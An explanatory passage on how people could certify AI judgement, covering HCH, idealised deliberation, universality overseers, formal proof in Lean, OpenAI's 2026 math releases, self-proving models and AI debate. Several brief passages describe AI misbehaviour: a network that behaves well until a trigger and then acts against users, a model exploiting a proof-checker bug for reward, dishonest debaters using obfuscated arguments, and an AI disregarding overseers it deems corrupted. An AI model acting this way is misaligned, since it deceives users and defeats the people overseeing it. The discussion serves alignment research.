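If someone asks Hugh whether the foundation should fund a vaccine trial, he might ask one copy of himself whether the budget is realistic, another whether earlier trials of the vaccine went well, and a third how many people would benefit. The copy working on earlier trials might ask other copies to read one trial each. Hugh combines the replies into his answer, which is the output of HCH. The group is idealised only in how much help Hugh gets, since every member is a copy of him with his actual knowledge and character.

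Christiano called this the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he thought it had plenty of problems. A practical version would replace the perfect copies with an algorithm that predicts what Hugh would say after consulting that same algorithm. Amplification is a way to train a model towards something like this. Christiano didn't know whether the practical version would keep all the abilities of the underlying algorithm or still reflect Hugh's judgement.

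A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* pointed out that the definition may have many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if Hugh repeats whatever the machine tells him, a machine that always answers "yes" imitates him perfectly, and so does one that always answers "no". Limiting the depth of the tree solves this, because the copies at the bottom then have to answer without help, and their answers determine those of all the copies above them.

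### Researchers with plenty of time

Vladimir Nesov, replying to Dai in the comments on *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*, proposed defining an AI's goal as whatever a simulated research team eventually concludes about morality and philosophy. The team members would be whole-brain emulations, computer simulations detailed enough to think as particular people do. These conclusions would be unknown at first, but the AI could still protect the definition, deal with outside threats, and acquire the computing power to run the team. The researchers needn't be wiser than today's, but they would have a great deal of time, nothing outside could destroy them, and they could work out how to organise their own society.

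Dai repeated his objection to Christiano's design, that nobody could safely test such an AI first. Nesov saw testing the emulations and testing the AI as separate problems. People could test emulations in the usual way while developing the technology, and they could test the AI by checking that it evaluates simpler programs they understand. Dai then realised that he had misread the proposal by assuming that the AI itself would invent emulation. He still worried that cruder brain-inspired AI would probably arrive before faithful emulations, so an AI project that waited for emulations would come too late. Nesov agreed that waiting was risky but saw no realistic plan without it.

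The long reflection is a less idealised standard. The group is humanity itself, given safety and enough time to think before doing anything irreversible. Emulations could shorten the wait because they might think faster than people. The output is whatever humanity decides, and some of it may be visible only in how people then live. The drawback for certification is that the results will not be known until long after they are needed.

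In 2018 Dai suggested a hybrid of real and idealised people. His idealised people are emulations living together in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment. Nothing there confronts them with situations they aren't ready for, and no powerful outsider can manipulate them. The proposal works as follows:

1. The builders give the AI a final goal that refers to what these people would endorse in reflective equilibrium.
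2. Computing this directly would take far too much computing power, so they add a hint: for now, the AI can serve the goal by learning from actual humans.
3. If actual humans later become corrupted, the AI may by then be powerful enough to stop relying on them and work out what to do directly from the final goal.

Real people are therefore evidence about the standard, and the AI can discard that evidence if it becomes unreliable. But from the outside, an AI that stops listening to its overseers because it considers them corrupted looks much like one that has simply stopped obeying.

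Shah objected that he would often trust real humans in a difficult situation more than idealised ones reasoning about it from somewhere comfortable. Christiano replied that if an experience improves people's views, the idealised people can choose to have it. Shah accepted this, but people might refuse some experiences, such as waterboarding, even if having them would help them decide how to treat others who face them. Christiano also passed on two worries from others. Idealised people might conclude that they are living in a simulation and behave differently because of it, or they might make choices that benefit themselves rather than the real people they stand for.

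### Choosing the idealisation

All these proposals require choices that measurement can't settle. Someone must decide whether the group should be everyone alive, a team of philosophers, or one careful person copied many times, and whether people who "knew more" should also know what it is like to fight in a war. Making these choices requires philosophy, which the comparison with a group was supposed to make unnecessary. Yudkowsky was aware of the problem, and noted that one could attach the label "volition-extrapolating" to a process that imagines a person, Fred, replaced by a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves.

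Yudkowsky answered that the programmers' first definition of how to extrapolate humanity's wishes only has to be good enough to find the definition humanity would prefer. This helps if different reasonable starting definitions lead to the same result, but he acknowledged that they might lead to different results, each consistent by its own standards. The programmers' choice would then have permanent effects, and the group's approval of its own procedure would be no evidence that they had chosen well. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values don't converge as one of the proposal's main problems.

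One critic thinks Dai makes such choices sound harder than they are, because Dai may be mistaking indecision between incompatible ways of reasoning for uncertainty about a question with an objective answer. If there is no fact about which idealisation is right, choosing any one of them would not be an error.

That may be true, but it weakens the certificate, because the choice of group becomes one of its assumptions. Someone who would have chosen a different group learns little from it. Yudkowsky started with everyone for a practical reason. A collective procedure can later hand decisions back to individuals, but he thought one that starts with individuals couldn't easily become collective. His argument is about keeping options open and doesn't show that everyone's combined judgement is the best available.

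### When deliberation goes wrong

People who reflect for a long time may also reach terrible conclusions. Dai is very worried that people understand so little about how or why human deliberation leads to good outcomes. He thinks a person deliberating alone is highly likely to get stuck or go badly wrong, and that groups often do too. Civilisation as a whole seems to make progress in the very long run, but he calls this at best a fragile process that nobody knows how to preserve reliably or reproduce artificially.

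Idealisation faces a serious problem because improving a group's conditions requires knowing which conditions matter. People might get closer to the truth if they had unlimited time, or deadlines, hunger and ridicule from neighbours might be what keeps their theories realistic. In that case, an idealised group without those pressures would drift further from reality the longer it worked.

Dai described moral and philosophical reflection as one of humanity's built-in safety mechanisms, but a reader felt the opposite. He argued that reflection may produce a grand theory on which a whole class of people must die to bring about a golden age, and that what stops the theorist is a gut feeling that so much killing is wrong. Dai answered that gut feelings come from a narrow range of experience. He asked the reader to imagine a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have evolved by accident.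 May the player switch it off after saving its state? What if she never intends to resume it, or if identical copies are running elsewhere? Most people's instincts give little guidance here. Dai eventually suggested treating instinct and reflection as checks on each other, which seems sensible but leaves open which should give way when they conflict.

The size of the group in HCH creates a further danger. Christiano has considered trees of around 10¹⁰⁰ people, in which ideas that spread easily could outcompete true ones and even work against the purpose of the whole tree. He proposes having a similar tree look for the best argument that a transcript is problematic and then judge whether to reject the transcript. This check runs three times, and the majority decides. Suppose a transcript goes bad one time in a million and a check, which takes more work, goes bad one time in 100,000. If the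 checks fail independently, at least two of the three will fail only about three times in ten billion. But some questions may mislead nearly everyone who considers them, in which case the checks would fail together and repeating them would achieve very little.

### Questions beyond human concepts

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer argues that people may lack the concepts to guide a far more intelligent system, even one willing to follow them. Nobody can give an example of an option that no human could think of, so he imagines memoirs by humans who serve ants.

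In one memoir, humans run a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences, which tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. Asking the ants has proved hopeless, so the Council interprets their behaviour. It decides, amid controversy, that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster.

This Council is extrapolating volition, and Conitzer doubts that its question is meaningful. Ants that could understand relativity would be so different that it is unclear why their wishes should count as those of the original ants. The Council might instead maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But that would be its own view of what is good for ants, and the ants would have no say in it, despite what the Council's name suggests.

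Yudkowsky's rules contain a partial answer. If there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake for reasons we can't comprehend, he thinks the AI shouldn't push people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. The influence of extrapolated selves whom we can't understand would therefore mostly be limited to blocking actions.

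But such caution can allow preventable harm. In another of Conitzer's memoirs, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise. When a fungus spreads, the humans steer infected ants away from the colony. They may not use an antifungal because no ant could understand it, and many colonies collapse.

Conitzer also considers reasons the analogy might not apply. Perhaps people can learn to understand anything important with language, culture and help from AI. He finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to a maximum, but he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of it, and notes how little intuitive grasp of quantum physics people have gained in a century. His objection is a strong one against using any human group as the standard for everything a superintelligent system might do. It matters much less for systems that handle questions people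 can already understand, such as a grant panel's questions about a budget.

### Matching a group and beating it

A perfect match with a group certifies no more than the group's own quality. One might expect an imitator to be stuck at the human level as well, but Tom Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, describes five ways in which it could do better than the people it imitates:

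- It can average out the noise in different people's answers.
- It can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist, which no single person can do.
- It can combine what different people know and answer questions that lie between their fields.
- It may start from better assumptions, and so find a cycle in astronomical records that the astronomers missed.
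- It can learn the tacit knowledge behind people's judgements and use it in ways they can't.

When an idealised panel's scores are noisy, certifying programs by how closely they match the panel's distribution can favour a less accurate program. Suppose the correct benefit score for a project is 6, and the panel, run repeatedly, gives 4, 6 or 9 equally often. Its squared errors are 4, 0 and 9, which average about 4.3. A program that always outputs the panel's average score, 6⅓, has a squared error of only about 0.1. But the panel never gives that score, so the total variation distance between the program and the panel is 1, the largest possible. A second program that picks 4, 6 or 9 with equal probability is at distance 0, so it would be certified over the first, even though its average squared error is as large as the panel's.

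Comparing decisions instead of scores makes the result less absurd, but the test still counts the program's better decisions as a deviation. With the foundation's threshold of 7, the panel would wrongly fund the project in a third of its runs and the averaging program never would, so the distance between them falls to one third.

Cunningham distinguishes four grades of "superhuman". A system's error may be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, the error of the best single person, or the error of the best person on each question. He thinks a system that imitates people can easily reach the first three grades by averaging their answers and combining their expertise. In 2023 he found no clear evidence of the fourth, and he said many tests couldn't reveal it because they treat human answers as correct.

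For some questions, it is reasonable to treat human answers as correct. Cunningham's example is the meaning of a sentence, which is roughly whatever the average person takes it to mean. If ethics works like that, with the idealised group in place of the average person, then no system can do better than match the group. But if even an idealised group can get ethical questions wrong, a system would have to repeat the group's mistakes to pass the test.

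### Knowing what the process knows

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* proposes a different standard, ascription universality, which requires an overseer to be at least as well informed as the process it oversees, even if their answers differ. If a network recommends a project because the applicant has hidden a debt, the overseer should know about the debt and can then reject the recommendation.

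Let C be any computation, such as a trained network, and A an overseer that answers questions. To find out what A believes, we ask it. We can't rely on C to answer honestly, or at all, so we attribute beliefs to it by any reasonable method. One method is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer what it must believe about the position. Another is to check how C's output depends on the facts: if a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can say that it "knows" the number is prime. Christiano admits that "reasonable" is vague. The main requirement is that the method doesn't itself do the difficult reasoning.

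Next comes a definition of "better informed". Let E be the expectations of the person judging the two systems, E₁ those of the overseer, and E₂ those attributed to C. The overseer dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

In words, whatever the judge learns about what the two believe, her best estimate of X is what she expects the overseer's estimate to be. Suppose the overseer gives an applicant a 20% chance of finishing a project and the network gives 90%. If the judge hears both numbers, she should settle on 20% rather than something in between, because she trusts the overseer to have already accounted for any information the network has. A family of overseers is ascription universal if, for every computation, the overseer matched to it dominates it. The overseer may be somewhat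 more powerful than the computation.

One of Christiano's examples is a search for a program that predicts the answers to past questions. Suppose the search finds a program that reasons from the rules of poker and the axiom that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. The overseer didn't know this about Bob, but it can follow the program's deductions about the past cases, see how well the axiom explains them, and use Bayes' rule to decide how strongly to believe it.

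Here is the calculation with invented numbers. According to the axiom, Bob's eyes twitch in 80% of the hands in which he bluffs and 20% of the others. The alternative is that they twitch half the time regardless. The overseer gives the axiom a starting probability of only 1%, since the search could have found many others. In 20 past hands, twitching goes with bluffing, and no twitching with honest play, 18 times. This record is about 756 times as likely if the axiom is true:

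(0.8¹⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5²⁰ ≈ 756

The odds on the axiom rise from 1:99 to about 7.6:1, a probability of 88%. Suppose Bob's eyes twitch in a new hand. If he bluffs half the time, the overseer should put the chance of a bluff at 0.88 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.5, or about 76%. The overseer has now recovered the program's information and can also explain the reasons for believing it.

Other computations are harder for the overseer to understand. If the program simulates a room containing Alice and Bob atom by atom, the overseer has to work out which patterns of atoms correspond to facts about Alice and Bob. Christiano worries most about programs whose methods work but don't resemble any reasoning that people know.

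This standard can distinguish between processes that an outcome test can't. Christiano points out that two computations can give the same outputs but deserve different levels of trust if one works out the answer and the other contains a wild guess that happens to be correct. Similarly, an overseer might reward a network for a novel that reads as if a talented person had written it, but a universal overseer would know if the network had copied it from an obscure book.

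Universality's guarantees would be limited. Whether one set of beliefs dominates another depends on the judge, so a company's engineers might reasonably trust an overseer that its users don't. One commenter thought that inferring a system's beliefs from its outputs was impossible in general, for much the same reason Armstrong gives about labels. Shah noted that the overseer knows only what the system knows now. A network could behave well until it sees that someone has factored a certain huge number, and then act against its users, without "knowing" in advance that it will. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, argued that if training has turned a search for ways to deceive into something like a lookup table, there may be no beliefs about deception left to attribute to the finished network, so the overseer would have to keep up with the whole training process.

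A working universal overseer would refute the opaque-parts claim, because people could certify something about a learned component without showing that its outcomes match anyone's. The overseer might still be an imagined group of humans, since HCH is one of Christiano's candidates. But that group would examine the network's reasoning, with access to its training data and tools for interpreting its internals, and the network would not have to imitate the group. Christiano thinks none of the practical versions he lists is plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

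## Mathematical proof: transparent processes and checkable answers

The foundation can define a correct budget total and prove that its program always produces one, without appealing to an idealised group. The proof covers every input and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of particular cases. Programmers can prove many transparent programs correct in this way, and can also prove some of an opaque program's answers correct.

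### Joining small proofs into a large one

In 1969, the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for what a piece of code achieves. {P} A {Q} means that if condition P holds before A runs, and A finishes, then condition Q holds afterwards. For code that runs in sequence, he gave this rule:

if {P} A {Q} and {Q} B {R}, then {P} A; B {R}

If A takes P to Q and B takes Q to R, then A followed by B takes P to R. Whoever checks B needs to know Q but not how A works.

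Suppose the foundation's hand-written program runs the field check and the capacity check, computes the benefit score, and makes the final decision, in that order. The foundation wants to prove R, "the program funds the project only if its field code is on the list". Let Q be the condition "if the field answer is yes, the code is on the list".

1. {any form} field check {Q}. The check answers yes only if it has just found the code on the list.
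2. {Q} capacity check {Q}, and {Q} benefit score {Q}. Neither step changes the form, the list or the field answer, so Q stays true.
3. {Q} decision {R}. The program funds a project only if the field answer is yes, and by Q the code is then on the list. If the program refuses, R holds anyway.

Applying the rule three times gives {any form} whole program {R}, which is the claim in the hand-written version's certificate. If someone later rewrites the capacity check, they only have to prove its part of step 2 again.

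Testing can't replace mathematical proof when failures have to be extremely rare. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, gives about one failure in 100 million hours as the standard for safety-critical tasks, and thinks nobody can currently reach it with AI components. Supporting that figure by testing alone, with the same 5% chance of error as in the foundation's test, would require running a system for about 34,000 years without a failure.

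Writing the proof requires examining every step of the program. Lipton (2014), in *Black Versus White Boxes*, argues that problems which force us to look inside a box are much harder than those that don't. Many of his examples are proofs that something cannot happen, such as that no small circuit can do a certain calculation. The claim that the program never funds a project whose code is missing is of this kind, but it is easier to prove because the program is very simple.

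Hoare's method can also expose the currency bug. The foundation wants the capacity check to establish that "if the capacity answer is yes, the past project cost at least half as much as this one". Comparing two numbers establishes this only if both amounts are in the same currency. The proof therefore needs a shared currency as a precondition, and no earlier step guarantees it, so the engineers have to add a conversion step or accept only forms in dollars. But they find the bug only because they wrote the condition in terms of cost. If they had written "the first number is at least half the second", the proof would have succeeded despite the bug.

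With the neural network in place of the field check, the chain breaks at the first link. The engineers would need to prove that if the network outputs yes, the project is in the foundation's field, and nobody has defined that in terms of the words in an application. (Researchers have proved some facts about the internals of small networks, but this is not one of them.)

### Who checks the proof

The proof above is short enough to check by reading. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for a program of about 8,700 lines of C code. Few people would read a proof that long, and those who did could easily miss something.

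The team therefore used a proof assistant, a program that lets people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language and checks each step. Much recent mathematics by AI systems uses the proof assistant Lean.

In Lean, a proof is an object whose type is the statement it proves, much as 7 has the type "whole number". People rarely write these objects out in full. Instead, they give commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and large, complicated programs carry out the commands and build the object. A small part of Lean, the kernel, then works out the object's type from a short list of fixed rules, and Lean rejects the proof if that type doesn't match the theorem.

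Users have to trust the kernel but not the programs that build the proof. A bug in one of those programs can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a false theorem. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician, a fraud or a neural network wrote the proof.

Some trust is still necessary. An author can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, and can add new axioms, so anyone who relies on a Lean proof should check for both. The kernel could also have a bug, and programmers have found kernel bugs in several proof assistants. This matters more when the author is an AI system, because training that rewards a model for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting a bug. But a kernel is small enough for experts to read, and a second team can independently write another kernel to check the same proof.

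### Proving the wrong thing

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may be wrong. For example, a program that refuses every applicant satisfies the foundation's theorem. The engineers should also prove that the program funds every project that meets the three conditions.

Other mistakes are harder to notice. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and since none of them is negative, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. If an engineer uses natural numbers to represent an applicant's remaining funds, they can prove that nobody ever has a negative balance. The proof is valid, but it doesn't rule out overspending, because an applicant who has overspent by a million dollars also has a balance of 0.

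Experienced teams make such mistakes as well. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) examined three formally verified distributed systems (programs that run across many computers) and found 16 bugs, some serious enough to crash servers or return wrong results. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unverified code around the proofs. The proofs had worked very well, since the researchers found no bugs in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

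People can often repair a specification by thinking harder about what they want, but that won't settle whether the foundation's rule is fair to newcomers.

### Too many parts to survey

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used computers to settle whether whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no solution of a² + b² = c² has all three numbers in the same colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility takes up about 200 terabytes. Each step is elementary, and a program has checked them all, but nobody will ever read the proof, and anyone who did would probably still not know why the colouring first becomes impossible at 7,825.

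That is a problem for the transparent-parts claim, which holds that transparent parts provide both algorithmic and philosophical verification. Every part of this proof is transparent, and its algorithmic verification is excellent. But nobody has white-box understanding of the whole, because the only reason anyone can give for trusting most of the steps is that a program checked them. Mathematicians are used to something similar. Lipton notes that many of them use the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose full proof only a few experts understand.

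Grant rules can grow in the same way. A table of points with 40 yes-or-no items distinguishes about a trillion kinds of applicant. Even if each item looks reasonable on its own, a combination that no one thought about may exclude nearly every project from small countries. Without reading every case, the foundation can prove general facts about the table, such as that helping more people never lowers a project's score. Such proofs help a good deal with the problems that someone thinks to look for.

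### An opaque producer and a transparent checker

Hoare's composition rule does not require anyone to understand A. Suppose a neural network receives a mathematical statement and outputs what may or may not be a proof of it. A checker then releases the proof only if the Lean kernel accepts it. The engineers can't prove anything useful about the network, so its postcondition is just "some output". But the checker takes "some output" to "every released proof is valid", and the rule gives

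{any statement} network; checker {every released proof is valid}

The whole system now has a certificate for every possible input, although nobody understands its main component. This refutes the opaque-parts claim as it stands, because the certificate doesn't depend on a comparison with any group of humans. The certificate covers the network's answers and not its reasoning, which a defender of the claim could raise as an objection. But for most purposes, people wanted to know about the reasoning only because they couldn't check the answers.

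The certificate doesn't promise that the system will ever release anything. A network that outputs random symbols would satisfy it too.

In mathematics, a checker can also take the place of an answer key, which philosophers lack. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom asked AI systems to prove or disprove, in Lean, 68 open conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. Although nobody knew the answers beforehand, there is no need to argue about the score, provided that the Lean versions of the conjectures are right.

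Scoring proofs takes much longer without a formal checker. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten research-level problems of the First Proof challenge and published written arguments. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether such arguments are correct without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, the company came to believe that at least five were probably right, but experts concluded that one it had been confident about was wrong.

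### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a Lean proof. The collection runs to 249 pages, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that a model generated the arguments and that the company takes responsibility for the correctness of the manuscripts and the formal proofs. Readers hardly need that assurance to trust that a theorem with a Lean proof is true, but it still matters for the rest of the manuscript, such as the explanation of what the theorem means.

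A much larger release followed on 6 October. It covered 372 problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing each, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and admits that some of the unformalised results may be flawed.

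OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used a construction that depended on that argument. All three came from a group without Lean proofs, according to the blogger Zvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations.

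Seventeen of 722 is a little over 2%. Zvi argues that the model's own checking must be pretty good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found far more. But he was writing soon after the release, and people find mistakes only in papers they can follow. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the majority that have no Lean proof.

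Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would be useful evidence about the unformalised results. Suppose, for illustration, that the model writes a convincing but wrong proof for one problem in 100. With 4,000 attempts, about 40 of the apparent solutions would be wrong, which is more than a tenth of 372. How much to trust an unformalised solution therefore depends on how many problems the model tried and how it selected what to report, whereas a valid Lean proof is equally reliable however many other attempts failed.

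Later in October, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the company published a Lean proof and that a group of independent computer scientists, including two who had proposed the hypothesis, agreed to verify and explain the result. OpenAI also claimed a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI has kept this 1,147-page proof private while five physicists try to convince themselves that it is correct, so nobody else can check it yet.

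### A valid proof of a different argument

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Its model found that solutions can break down. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to reach this result and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical English along with a Lean proof.

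Readers might assume that the Lean proof verifies the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that it doesn't. They begin with a much simpler example, the theorem that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claims that both factors are non-negative. At x = 0 that product is −1, whereas p(0) is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true and the Lean proof is fine, but the argument that the user submitted is still wrong.

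Bastounis and colleagues found two mismatches between the written Navier-Stokes proof and the Lean version. At one point, the written proof needs four more derivatives of a function than it controls in the result, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. At another, the Lean proof bounds a quantity involving pressure by a different formula and derives the bound differently. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times, and OpenAI has said that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

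The way people usually produce such translations explains the mismatch. An AI system drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, runs Lean, and revises the draft until Lean accepts it. This loop doesn't test whether the draft still follows the written argument. If the written argument has a mistake, Lean will accept only a draft that departs from that argument.

Translating the Lean proof back into English doesn't solve the problem, because someone then has to check that translation. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, so no program can do it for every text. A careful mathematician can still compare one paper with one formal proof, though Bastounis and colleagues found this slow and delicate. *Unit* (2026) proposes making the comparison easier by matching each concept in the text to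 one formal definition with the same name, and each lemma or step to one formal declaration. The proposal is meant to organise the work, not to test whether the text and the formal proof match.

The Lean certificate gives readers of OpenAI's paper good grounds to believe the theorem, but it doesn't cover the paper's explanation of why the theorem is true. Readers have no more reason to trust that explanation than other unrefereed mathematics. Those who miss this distinction may believe that they have white-box understanding of why the theorem is true when they have only read an uncertified explanation.

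### Models that prove their own answers

Lean is only one possible checker. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum (2024) consider any checking program V, which may also send questions to the model before accepting an answer.

By asking questions, a weak checker can verify claims she couldn't check alone. For example, a colour-blind judge can test someone's claim that two balls differ in colour. She hides the balls behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls look the same to everyone, the other person can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, she can be confident that the colours differ, even though she can't see the difference.

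V must be sound, meaning that for every input and every possible model, it accepts any wrong answer with at most a small probability s. A model is self-proving to degree β if V accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Soundness holds for every input, including those an adversary has chosen, whereas β is an average over typical inputs, like ordinary test accuracy, and may fall when the inputs change.

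The researchers tried this with the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model proves this by supplying the multipliers −1 and 3, since

−1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6

V checks the sum and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 6 and can't be larger than 6. If the model had claimed 3 instead, no multipliers would make the sum equal 3, because every such sum is a multiple of 6.

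After ordinary training, a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, gave the right divisor for nearly all pairs but no proofs. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved its answer about 60% of the time. Further training with rewards from V raised this to 78%. The rate was highest, at 96%, after training on proofs that also showed the calculation's intermediate steps. The remaining failures do no harm if users discard every answer without an accepted proof.

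There is also a theorem that training on accepted proofs will work if the training objective is concave, meaning roughly that it has a single peak, but this is generally untrue of large networks. Soundness doesn't depend on this assumption or on anything else about the model, but it does require a definition of the right answer precise enough to build V. The foundation has such a definition for the total of a budget, but not for whether a film festival counts as public health.

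### Debate with a human judge

For questions of that kind, the final check has to involve a person. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training two AI systems to argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, who decides which made the better case.

They supported this with an analogy from complexity theory, in which a program with limited time takes the place of the human. Such a judge can settle certain problems alone. If one adviser supplies solutions to check, it can settle those in NP. With two opponents who both play optimally, a debate of moderate length lets it settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long that takes. ("Limited" and "moderate" here mean at most some fixed power of the length of the question.)

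A board game shows where the extra power comes from. A complete winning strategy has to cover every reply the opponent could make, so for a large game it would be far too long to write down. But if two perfect players play one game from a position, the judge only has to see who won. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gives a similar account in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan. She compares the argument for an answer to a tree of claims, each resting on further claims. The debaters follow a single path down the tree until they reach a claim that a person can check. If a determined opponent chose the path and the last claim still holds up, the whole tree is probably sound.

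The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly, which may take an astronomical amount of computing, and that the judge gets the last step right. Barnes points out that winning a debate is evidence for an answer only if the losing side argued well. She also doubts that debate works for knowledge that comes from experience rather than step-by-step reasoning. If one side claims that a rule of thumb fitted all its training data, the judge can't go through the data to check.

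### Debates that both sides can afford

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2023) reduced the computation that honest debaters need. It also included human judgement explicitly in the mathematics, as a "human oracle" that answers each small question yes with some probability, as a person might if asked the same question many times.

The theorem applies to a written procedure that takes T steps and consults this oracle along the way. The procedure must be stable, meaning that changing the oracle's probabilities by at most ε on every question never changes the probability of the final answer by more than Kε. A smaller K means a more stable procedure. When K is small, there is a debate that an honest side can win with not much more computation than the procedure itself takes, even against a dishonest side with exponentially more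 computation. The number of human judgements the debate needs depends on K rather than on T.

Roughly, one side carries out the procedure and states the oracle's probability at each point, and the other side disputes one of those probabilities. The judge then asks people only the question that probability describes. Detecting an error of about 1/K takes on the order of K² answers.

Suppose a procedure asks 100 small questions about a vaccine trial, and each has a 99% chance of being answered yes. If the procedure returns one of the 100 answers at random, it returns yes 99% of the time. Lowering the chance for every question to 98% lowers the chance of a final yes to 98%, so K is 1. If the procedure instead returns yes only when all 100 answers are yes, the chance of a final yes is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the same change lowers it to about 13%. K can then be as large as 100, so the debate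 may need about 10,000 human answers to replace a procedure that asked for only 100.

Another assumption is that the right answer is, by definition, whatever the procedure would conclude with these human judgements. The procedure is therefore effectively an idealised human group, much like HCH. If the people consulted share a prejudice about small charities, a perfect debate will reproduce that prejudice.

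### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also break a false claim into many plausible sub-claims, at least one of which must be wrong, without either side knowing which. Barnes and Christiano described this in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments. An honest opponent may be sure that the argument fails but unable to find the flaw with any realistic amount of computing. The 2023 theorem avoids this problem by assuming a procedure that the honest side can carry out from start to finish, but for many questions nobody has such a procedure.

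*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem with a debate between two systems. The prover divides its claim into sub-claims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. The debate then moves to the sub-claim in dispute and continues until it reaches one a person can judge.

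Suppose the prover's claim needs all of 100 sub-claims to be true, and one of them is false, but neither side can tell which. The estimator no longer has to find the false one. It can give every sub-claim a probability of 99%, which leaves the whole claim in serious doubt. To win, the prover would have to identify a bad estimate, but it can't tell which sub-claim is false either.

The same estimates would also defeat an honest prover whose 100 sub-claims are all true. Each estimate is then only one percentage point too low, which is too small an error for a challenge to expose, but together they make a true claim look doubtful. The theorem therefore also requires the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion. An argument that needs any 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence is stable. To defeat it, the estimator would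 have to be badly wrong about many of them, and the prover could challenge one of those estimates.

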